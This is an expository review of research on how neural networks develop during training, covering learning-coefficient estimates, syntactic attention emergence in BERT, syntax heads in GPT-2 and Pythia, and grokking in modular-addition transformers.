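Under the rule for combining evidence, a curve that stays level counts against a reorganisation only to the extent that a reorganisation would have moved it. If the network changes by making many gently curved directions flat, the trace should barely move, so the lack of a boundary in the trace is weak evidence against one. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 also have behavioural support from outside the LLC, because they are clearly visible in the regression model's loss.

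But the curvature had its own turning points. It began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise around step 120,000, close to the LLC boundary at 126,000. The earlier turn has no counterpart in the LLC, but around step 23,000 the model stopped getting better at refining its predictions with later examples. Dividing training by curvature could therefore also have produced a boundary that matched a change in behaviour. A model that learns many things changes its behaviour at many points, so a match with the LLC is less impressive.

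The two measures are also less distinct in practice than in theory. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the LLC estimate for a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i}, \qquad s = \frac{t}{\gamma}.$$

In the example above, $s = 100$ gives an estimate of 50.0, close to the true LLC. With $s = 0.0001$, the estimate is 0.05, and 90% of it comes from the single steep direction, which also dominates the trace. An LLC estimate with a tight tether therefore mostly measures curvature.

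Ji and colleagues computed such estimates for the 144 attention heads and MLP layers of Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights. They replaced the loss with the distance between the altered model's predictions and the checkpoint's. This distance is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a true minimum. They also kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, whereas the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size. Within those limits, quartic effects typically made up 0.03% of the estimate at one large setting of $s$. At least in this model, the estimate differed from the trace because it counts directions, and higher-order degeneracy, which the Hessian cannot detect, contributed very little to the difference.

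### From coincidence to cause

Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the LLC roughly coincide with other changes. They describe this as preliminary evidence of a link and leave a test of causation to future work. One 2025 version of the paper uses the word "drives" in its title, but the journal version, also from 2025, is titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, which fits the evidence better. The cause could easily run the other way. When a network forms a new circuit, more of its weights have to keep particular values, which raises the LLC.

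Ji and colleagues examined the link more closely by following individual components of Pythia-1B through 154 checkpoints. They used interventions to identify 26 components that help the model solve a bracket-matching task, then compared each component's loss geometry with the effect of removing it. Between adjacent checkpoints, changes in the trace of a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removal. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when each component's trace was paired with the median effect across all components, so much of the agreement comes from a trend shared by the whole model.

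The LLC-like count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of the circuit. Its changes correlated with the effect of removing a component at 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for those inside. Ji and colleagues explain that a working component becomes more important along directions that are already constrained, which leaves the count unchanged. A constant LLC therefore does not show that a circuit has stopped developing.

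A related measure, the susceptibility, connects a component to particular tokens. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ after the text $x$, it is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\bigr),$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in the overall loss when only the head's weights vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $L$ is the overall loss. Suppose that the changes to a head that do most harm overall do even more harm to the prediction of "Potter". The susceptibility is then negative, which suggests that the head supports this prediction. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

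In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the same 3-million-weight language model. They plotted the results with UMAP, which places points with similar values near one another. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, roughly during LM4, tokens that complete a repeated pair moved away from the rest. The plots also revealed a previously unknown group of spaces and line breaks, arranged by how many others came before them. Wang and colleagues infer that the model learns to count such tokens, although they cannot yet say how.

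Wang and colleagues studied one seed closely and three others only in part. All four runs ended with the group of spacing tokens. In the main run the group first broke away from the other tokens, but in two of the others it formed without that step, so the step is not necessary. The plots are also not an independent test of the LLC boundaries, because the plotted checkpoints were chosen from the LLC stages and susceptibilities come from the same kind of sampling as the LLC. A susceptibility approximates how much a head's own LLC estimate would change if the token became slightly more common in the data.

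Wang and Murfet (2026) used this relationship to intervene in training in *Patterning*. They selected the tokens most closely connected to the induction circuit, using susceptibilities, and multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four seeds per multiplier. Multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while 2 and 4 made them form earlier. This confirms that susceptibilities identify tokens the circuit learns from, but it does not show that degeneracy caused the circuit to form. Removing the training signal for copying should prevent induction heads under any theory, as it did for Şahin and colleagues.

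Their other experiment comes closer to testing the causal claim. Transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses from data that fit two rules equally well. One rule accepts only properly nested strings, and the other accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as ")(". The theory predicts that if two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable. If the LLCs differ by 0.5 and there are 10,000 examples, the Bayesian odds in its favour are about $10{,}000^{0.5}$, or 100 to 1.

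Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to design extra training strings that should raise the LLC of one solution but not the other. They then trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on strings that only the counting rule accepts, so a higher score means the models use the nesting rule more.

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
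| Original | – | – | 0.31 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.50 |

Both datasets shifted the models in the predicted direction, and all 100 models trained with the "almost nested" strings learned to count. This is the best evidence so far that the LLC helps to predict what a network will learn. But one of the two LLC predictions failed, and the gap between the solutions moved in the right direction only by accident.

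The intervention changed the data as well as the degeneracy. "Almost nested" strings might make the nesting rule harder to learn for some other reason and raise its LLC as a side effect. To test this, researchers could add strings that make the nesting rule just as hard to learn but leave the gap in LLC unchanged. If the models still switched to counting, the LLC would not be the cause.

The experiment also predicted which rule would prevail, but not when a change would happen. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched LLC changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

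## Syntactic attention in BERT: changing the structure during training

Wang and Murfet tested a causal claim by changing a model's training data, whereas Chen and colleagues changed an internal structure. Chen and colleagues penalised or rewarded certain attention patterns while the language model BERT trained, then compared its grammatical ability with that of an unaltered model. They also report a result that seems to contradict their main claim.

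### Reading attention as a parse

BERT learns by masked language modelling. A program hides about 15% of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Only the hidden tokens count towards the loss. Chen and colleagues trained 12-layer BERT models on books and Wikipedia, using three seeds for each version.

Linguists can describe a sentence as links between each word and its parent, the word it depends on. In "Small dogs chase cats", the parent of "small" is "dogs", and the parent of both "dogs" and "cats" is "chase". *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found attention heads that follow particular types of link, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

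To measure it, they treat each head as a crude parser. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$, the head's guess for the parent of word $i$ is

$$\arg\max_{j}\,\max(\alpha_{ij},\alpha_{ji}),$$

the word with the strongest attention link to it in either direction. For each type of link, they keep the head that guesses best. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of all links that these chosen heads get right. Suppose a test set has 600 subject links and 400 adjective links. If one head finds 70% of the subject links and another finds 90% of the adjective links, the UAS is (420 + 360)/1,000, or 78%.

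The method uses the known type of each link to pick a head, so the UAS overstates how well attention alone could parse a sentence. A head can also score well without tracking grammar. One that always attends to the next word would find the parent of "small" in the example. These flaws are the same at every checkpoint, so they do not explain a sudden rise in the UAS.

The grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the correct sentence is "These patients do respect themselves" and the incorrect one ends in "himself". BERT does not assign an ordinary probability to a whole sentence, so Chen and colleagues hide one token at a time and add up the results:

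$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i \ln P(x_i \mid \text{all the other tokens}).$$

BERT passes if the correct sentence gets the higher score. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

### Dating a jump

Chen and colleagues date each jump with the slope rule from the bracket example, which picks the step where the gain over the next $\Delta$ steps exceeds the gain over the previous $\Delta$ steps by the most. The answer can depend heavily on $\Delta$, as an invented series shows:

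| Step (thousands) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 34 | 46 | 58 |
| Change in gain, $\Delta$ = 5,000 | – | 0 | **10** | −10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Change in gain, $\Delta$ = 10,000 | – | – | 10 | −6 | 4 | **18** | 10 | – | – |

The break falls at step 10,000 with the shorter interval, just before a small isolated jump, and at step 25,000 with the longer one, where the score begins its long climb. Short intervals are also sensitive to noise, because a measurement that is 4 points too low adds 8 points to the change in gain at that step. Aoyama and Wilcox switched to a threshold for this reason, although the choice of threshold is also arbitrary. For a falling curve such as the loss, the sign of the difference must be reversed, or the rule marks the end of a drop instead of the beginning.

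The choice of interval matters less when a curve has one steep jump and is nearly flat elsewhere. BERT's UAS curve is close to this shape, since almost all of its rise happens in a brief window.

### Attention first, then grammar

In all three seeds, the loss drops steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The UAS jumps at the start of this drop and then levels off. BLiMP accuracy starts to rise steeply soon afterwards, while the loss is still falling. Chen and colleagues call the jump in UAS the structure onset and the start of the rise in BLiMP accuracy the capabilities onset.

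This order makes it unlikely that better grammar produced the attention pattern, but a common cause could still have produced both. The UAS may also respond earlier than BLiMP to the same gradual change.

Chen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The learning-rate warm-up ended at step 10,000 and the rate then fell steadily, so no scheduled change coincides with the drop. The optimiser might still have taken unusually large steps at that point, so that ordinary progress looked sudden. They therefore replotted the curves against three other measures of progress: the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values, and the approximate length of the path they had travelled. The jumps remained in all three plots.

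The jumps also remained with continuous scores, so right-or-wrong scoring did not create them. Chen and colleagues replaced the UAS with a measure of how much attention went to the correct word. For BLiMP, they used $p/(p+\bar p)$, where $p$ and $\bar p$ are the probabilities of the correct and incorrect versions. The attention measure is the better check, because the BLiMP ratio is an S-shaped function of the difference in log-probabilities and can exaggerate a change in it.

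They concede that the change might not be abrupt with a different architecture or optimiser. In that case the timing would depend on how they trained BERT, but the attention pattern could still matter for grammar.

### Twenty-five finished runs

If syntactic attention produces grammatical ability, we might expect models with more of it to have better grammar. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 25 BERT models from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a public set of training runs with different seeds. Across the finished models, UAS correlated with neither loss nor BLiMP accuracy.

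Chen and colleagues report an $R^2$ of −2,821 for the loss and −317 for BLiMP. An ordinary straight-line fit has an $R^2$ between 0 and 1 on the data used to fit it, so they must have calculated these values some other way. A value of −317 means that the predictions had 318 times the squared error of guessing the average. The scatter plots are better evidence for the lack of correlation than these numbers.

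The result is a serious problem for any argument based only on the training curves. UAS and BLiMP both rise within a run, and when comparing finished runs removed that shared trend, no relationship was left.

Still, a structure can matter in every run without explaining the differences between runs. Suppose that each extra point of UAS really does add half a point to BLiMP accuracy. If the UAS rises from 10% to 50% during training, it adds 20 points. But finished models may all end up with nearly the same UAS. If its standard deviation between runs is 1 point, it contributes a standard deviation of only 0.5 points to BLiMP. If other differences between seeds contribute 2 points, the correlation between runs is

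$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+2^2}} = 0.24.$$

With 25 runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.24, a test would detect it only about one time in five.

The effect may also level off. If grammatical ability depends on reaching a UAS of 40% but a higher UAS doesn't improve it, the difference between runs that finish at 45% and 55% will not affect their grammatical ability. Or the structure may have been useful only while the model was learning, so its final strength doesn't matter.

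These possibilities could reconcile the null result with a causal role, but they are not evidence for one. A common cause explains the training curves and the finished runs equally well. Chen and colleagues cite the missing correlation as a reason for scepticism, and it is why their case depends on the intervention.

In the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints, the UAS rises sharply and levels off within the first 20,000 steps, somewhat earlier than in Chen and colleagues' own runs. BLiMP accuracy also seems to rise in that period, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first.

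### Promoting and suppressing the structure

For the intervention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\Bigl(\max_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{ij}+\max_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{ji}\Bigr),$$

where $D(i)$ contains the words whose parent is word $i$, according to an automatic parser. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words and a negative one rewards it.

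The maximum is taken over all heads in all layers. If three heads attend from "dogs" to "small" with strengths 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the penalty applies first to the head at 0.8, then to the head at 0.5 once the first falls below it. The model could still spread the information over many weak links.

The table shows averages over three seeds:

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
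|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither the structure onset nor the capabilities onset clearly appeared. At 100,000 steps, the suppressed models scored 17 points above chance on BLiMP, compared with 24 for the unaltered models, so they kept about 70% of the advantage over chance. Chen and colleagues describe the structure as necessary for grammatical capabilities, but these scores support that claim for only part of those capabilities. They acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it lost.

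The penalty might have made BERT worse at everything, including grammar. Comparing models at different points in training helps test this. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had almost the same loss as the unaltered models after 100,000 (1.76 and 1.77), and similar average scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks (0.73 and 0.74). But their BLiMP accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the unaltered models. General damage does not easily explain this gap in grammar, because the models were otherwise about equally good. The gap is a little over two standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence from three seeds.

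Promoting the structure did not improve BLiMP accuracy at 100,000 steps, and the small gain at 300,000 is well within the margin of error. It also raised the loss by 0.62 nats, so the promoted models gave the correct token, in the geometric average, little more than half the probability that the unaltered models did. The reward applies to attention between linked words whether or not that attention helps prediction. More syntactic attention therefore does not always help, and a limit to its benefit would also help explain why the finished MultiBERTs runs show no correlation.

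### Competition with another strategy

The suppressed models' loss began to drop at around 6,000 steps, well before the structure onset in unaltered models, and was lower than theirs for a while. Chen and colleagues infer that BERT has another way to improve, which syntactic attention normally inhibits.

They suggest that this alternative strategy uses distant context. To test this, they hid one token in short passages of various lengths and measured how well the models predicted it. The suppressed models improved first on the longest passages and later on shorter ones, and their attention was less concentrated on nearby words. The improvements came one after another while the overall loss fell smoothly, much like the hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues later found in other models.

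Chen and colleagues then removed the penalty at different times. After a brief suppression, the UAS jumped sooner and further than in unaltered models. With longer suppression, the jump shrank and eventually disappeared. Models released from the penalty around step 6,000, in the middle of the switch to the alternative strategy, performed worst at 100,000 steps. The pattern was similar when every model trained for exactly 50,000 steps after its release, so lost training time does not explain the pattern.

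These results are good evidence that the timing of the intervention matters, and they are consistent with competition between strategies. They are weaker evidence about what the competing strategy is, because Chen and colleagues never suppressed or promoted it separately.

The apparent benefit of suppressing the structure for 3,000 steps is less certain. The loss was 1.75 instead of 1.77, but Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps from several options because it gave the lowest loss at that same checkpoint. Choosing the best of several results tends to favour lucky ones. By 300,000 steps the difference was no longer significant, so brief suppression may speed up learning without producing a better final model.

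### What else the penalty changed

The penalty may have affected more than syntactic attention. In English, a word's parent is often right next to it, so penalising attention to parents also penalises attention to neighbouring words. A model that uses nearby words less could fail BLiMP questions even if grammatical links were unimportant. This is a real possibility because the suppressed models did attend less to nearby words.

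Chen and colleagues reply that their intervention is as narrow as they could make it and targets syntactic structure specifically. They accept that the important property may be something strongly associated with syntactic attention rather than the attention itself. They add that whenever they shifted the structure onset, the capabilities onset still came after it.

That last observation rules out the possibility that the two changes were unrelated and happened at similar times by coincidence. It does not distinguish attention to syntax from attention to nearby words, because the same penalty would delay both. A control could distinguish them by penalising attention between pairs of words that are equally close but not grammatically linked, with $\lambda$ set so that total attention to nearby words falls by the same amount. If BLiMP accuracy fell as much, the syntactic interpretation would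 be wrong. Şahin and colleagues' control with randomly chosen tokens used the same principle.

### Repeating the test in other models

Aoyama and Wilcox used a similar penalty in two-layer models that predict the next word. In the unaltered model, the UAS rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With $\lambda = 0.001$ it rose briefly and then sank almost to zero, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it hardly rose at all. After the rise in the unaltered model, that model had the highest BLiMP accuracy, and models with stronger penalties had lower accuracy.

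This extends the main result to a different type of training and adds a graded response, which a single penalty strength could not show. It has the same weakness as the original, since both penalties reduce attention to neighbouring words. In the unaltered model, BLiMP accuracy began to rise at about 4 million tokens, before the UAS jumped, then paused before rising again. Some of the ability therefore came before the structure, which is consistent with the partial loss in BERT.

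Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, varied the amount of data instead of the loss. In ordinary training, a model that trains for longer also sees more text, so it is unclear whether the longer training or the additional text makes the structure appear. They trained a smaller BERT on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five seeds per size, and measured each model at the checkpoint where it predicted new text best. The UAS was low for small sets and rose sharply over a limited range of sizes. When they followed training on three of the sizes, the sudden drop in loss appeared only with enough data, while models with little data soon began to memorise it.

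They explain this with a simplified attention model that they could analyse mathematically. Let $m$ measure how closely a head matches a hidden feature of the data, $D$ the length of the token vectors and $\alpha$ the number of training sequences divided by $D$. With a strong penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the training loss near $m = 0$ is approximately

$$\frac{L}{D} \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac12(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2,$$

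where $C$ measures how much a better match improves predictions. If $\alpha$ is below $\lambda/C$, the loss is lowest at $m = 0$ and the head ignores the feature. Above that value, $m = 0$ becomes the top of a hill and the head specialises. With $\lambda = 3$ and $C = 0.5$, the threshold is $\alpha = 6$, or 30,000 sequences if $D = 5{,}000$.

When the same model trains on a constant stream of new data, $m$ grows in proportion to $e^{C\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time. A larger $C$ therefore reduces both the data and the time needed. In the limit of very large $D$, the change with $\alpha$ is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Catteau and colleagues regard their BERT results as strong support for a phase transition in BERT too, but they note that experiments on finite models can't prove it. The critical number of sequences in BERT also depended on the learning rate, so the optimiser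 had some influence.

Their runs varied most between seeds near the size at which the structure emerged. Runs near that size may be better than a set of fully trained models for looking for a correlation between UAS and grammar, because they differ more in how much of the structure they have.

### Heads that outlast their use

Chen and colleagues mention vestigial structures as a reason to distrust tests on finished models. An attention head may have helped a model learn grammar, then lost that role but kept its attention pattern.

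Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, found heads in GPT-2 that may fit this description. Four heads in its smallest version usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences beginning like "The woman by the window is", Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "window". They then compared the probabilities of a continuation that suits the woman ("amused") and one that suits the window ("dusty"). Their score is

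$$\sigma = \frac{P - P_{\text{window}}}{P_{\text{woman}} - P_{\text{window}}},$$

where $P$ is the probability of "amused" when the model can choose only between the two words, and the other terms come from sentences in which one noun appears alone. A score of 1 means that the model treats the woman as the subject, and 0 means that it treats the window as the subject.

The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly preferred the true subject. On this measure, redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of the simulated comparisons, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. But a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, showed a stronger effect for the subject heads. The experiment used 48 sentences of a single type.

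Timkey and Linzen suggest that other components may carry the same information, or that the heads may be vestiges of an earlier stage. They could not test the second explanation because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public. Their result does not contradict the claim by Chen and colleagues, which is about what a model needs while it learns.

Other fully trained models do seem to use such heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the output of three heads in Pythia-1B improved or maintained BLiMP accuracy. For subject-verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences with other words between the subject and the verb, where attending to a neighbouring word is not enough.

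In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models, which have the training checkpoints that GPT-2 lacks. They tested how the models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Across ten seeds of a model with 410 million weights, median accuracy was already 97% at step 2,000 of 143,000. At a series of checkpoints, they replaced each attention head's output with its average, or with its output for a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, and measured how much the model's preference shifted.

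The heads responsible kept changing long after the models had learned the task. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 contributed most to the task at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. One of the two early heads kept a smaller role, and the other contributed little by the end. Testing only the finished model would have missed much of that head's earlier importance.

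Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit serves as a scaffold for the later one. Their measurements show that the later circuit replaces the early one, but the later head might have developed just as well without the earlier heads. To test this, researchers could suppress the two early heads during the first 18,000 steps and see whether the head in layer 13 still takes over.

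## Grokking: a sudden jump in test accuracy and gradual change inside

In BERT, the attention patterns and grammar scores both changed within a short stretch of training. In grokking, however, a network's test accuracy jumps long after the mechanism that produces it has started to form.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn about it only from the table. One network, trained on half the table, answered almost all its training examples correctly before step 1,000. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

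Power and colleagues left out weight decay in that run to show how long the delay can be. The delay also depends on the amount of data. When the training set was about 25–30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

### How a transformer adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these quickly, and generalised after about 10,000 epochs. They found this algorithm in the finished network:

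1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, places $a$ and $b$ on a circle at the angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, $x$ and $y$, with trigonometric identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

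The network does this at several frequencies and adds the scores. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Their sum is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
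| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies helps even more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on frequency 14 alone, but −0.990 on frequency 35.

The network used five key frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing all other frequencies from the scores lowered the loss by 70%, so the circuit that uses the key frequencies is sufficient for the task. When Nanda and colleagues instead removed the ten directions that carry the key frequencies from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. Networks trained with four other seeds used the same algorithm,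 but each had a different set of three or four key frequencies.

### Two losses built from the circuit

Nanda and colleagues then applied these ablations to earlier checkpoints. To calculate the restricted loss, they deleted everything from the scores except a constant and the key-frequency waves in $a+b$. This loss falls when the circuit can solve the task by itself. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and tested the network on its training data. A network that has memorised the data doesn't need these frequencies, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

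Both are progress measures, quantities that move steadily towards a later, sudden change in performance. They divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

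For 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses barely changed while the network shifted from memorising answers to calculating them. Test accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

A simplified calculation shows how cleanup alone can produce a jump in test accuracy. Suppose that, on an unseen pair, the circuit scores the correct answer 1 point above each of the 112 wrong ones, and the remains of memorisation add independent random noise to every score. Cleanup shrinks this noise while the circuit stays the same. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correct answer scores highest about 8% of the time. This rises to about 31% at a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 91% at 0.25.

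Two of the internal probes changed sharply during cleanup. The sum of the squared weights fell, and the embedding became more concentrated on a few frequencies. These were real changes inside the network, but the circuit for addition was already in place. A researcher with only these two probes and the test loss would have seen all three curves change sharply at the same time, and might have wrongly concluded that the network learned to add at that moment.

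Measures built from a known mechanism are therefore stronger evidence than generic ones. The restricted loss can fall only if the key frequencies carry correct answers, while the size of the weights can fall for many reasons. The two losses still share a possible flaw, because both depend on frequencies chosen from the finished network, and any measure of similarity to the final state tends to rise as training approaches it. Nanda and colleagues partly address this with a version that excludes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest loss. This version gave broadly similar curves and did not require choosing the frequencies in advance.

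But even that version requires knowing the algorithm, which took a lot of manual work to find. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A restricted loss that uses the first run's frequencies could miss most of the progress in a run with a different seed. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come.

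### Hidden progress in learning parities

The idea of a progress measure came from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). They studied a task in which each input is a list of $n$ values, all 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ values matter. Knowing only some of them doesn't help. If three values matter, for example, the product of two of them matches the answer only half the time. The error typically stays at about 50% for a long time and then drops quickly.

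Results from Barak and colleagues suggest that training does not find the right combination by random search. A random search would succeed most often at the very start, but they saw no such early successes in a million runs. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights, not on the random choice of examples. Making the network wider, which would be like running more random searches at once, soon stopped helping.

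The gradient contains information that the error does not. For example, suppose a single neuron has five inputs, of which only the first two matter. It outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if this is positive and zero otherwise, and all its weights start at 1. With the loss that Barak and colleagues use in this example, gradient descent changes weight $i$ in proportion to the average of $y\,x_i$ over all combinations of inputs, where $y$ is the correct answer and combinations without a positive sum count as zero. This average is 3/16 for the two relevant weights and −1/16 for the others. The first step therefore separates the relevant weights from the others, although one such neuron can never compute the product of the two relevant inputs.

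They also analysed a simplified network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs with one relevant value. If $k=3$ and all the weights start at 1, each relevant weight $w$ grows according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1-t},$$

while the others stay at 1. With 100 inputs per group, $w$ has doubled at $t = 0.5$, but the error is still 49.8%. At $t = 0.9$ the weight is 10 and the error about 34%, and by $t = 0.97$ the error is about 0.1%. The weight grows throughout, but faster and faster, for the same reason as in the three-number model that explained clamping.

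In real networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose during the plateau, and it distinguished a network that was learning the task from one trained on random answers. They derived it from a theory of how training should progress, so unlike the restricted loss, it didn't require analyzing a finished network first.

### The Clock and the Pizza

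Two networks can generalise perfectly on the same task and still differ inside. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They use the name Clock for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, and report a second algorithm, the Pizza, in transformers whose attention is fixed and equal for all positions.

The Pizza also starts with two points on a circle, but it averages them instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on $a+b$. The network can identify this line using absolute values, without multiplying anything. The scores for answer $c$ are

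$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 5 + 1, but the Pizza gives 0.90 and 0.22, because 5 and 1 lie almost opposite each other on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the correct answer's score is unrelated to $a-b$, and found 0.17 in the fixed-attention network and 0.85 in the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75%.

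Zhong and colleagues moved networks from one type to the other by varying the mix of fixed and ordinary attention, although all the networks they compared had perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the rest largely unexplained.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded one Clock and one Pizza network from the original study and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. The researchers conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

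*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. In the table for 5 + 4, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives positive scores to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets.

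Whether two networks use different algorithms therefore depends partly on the level of description. But even these studies found some internal differences. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a doughnut-shaped arrangement instead of a disc in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports another difference, among thirty recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. All thirty learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones with 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining one.

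Different mechanisms can produce similar training curves. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy, and shows in a simple model that the gaps between these events can have different causes. Test accuracy can stay flat because the network has not learned the feature at all, or because irrelevant contributions still keep accuracy low after the network has learned the feature almost completely, as in the cleanup phase.

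### Moving the jump

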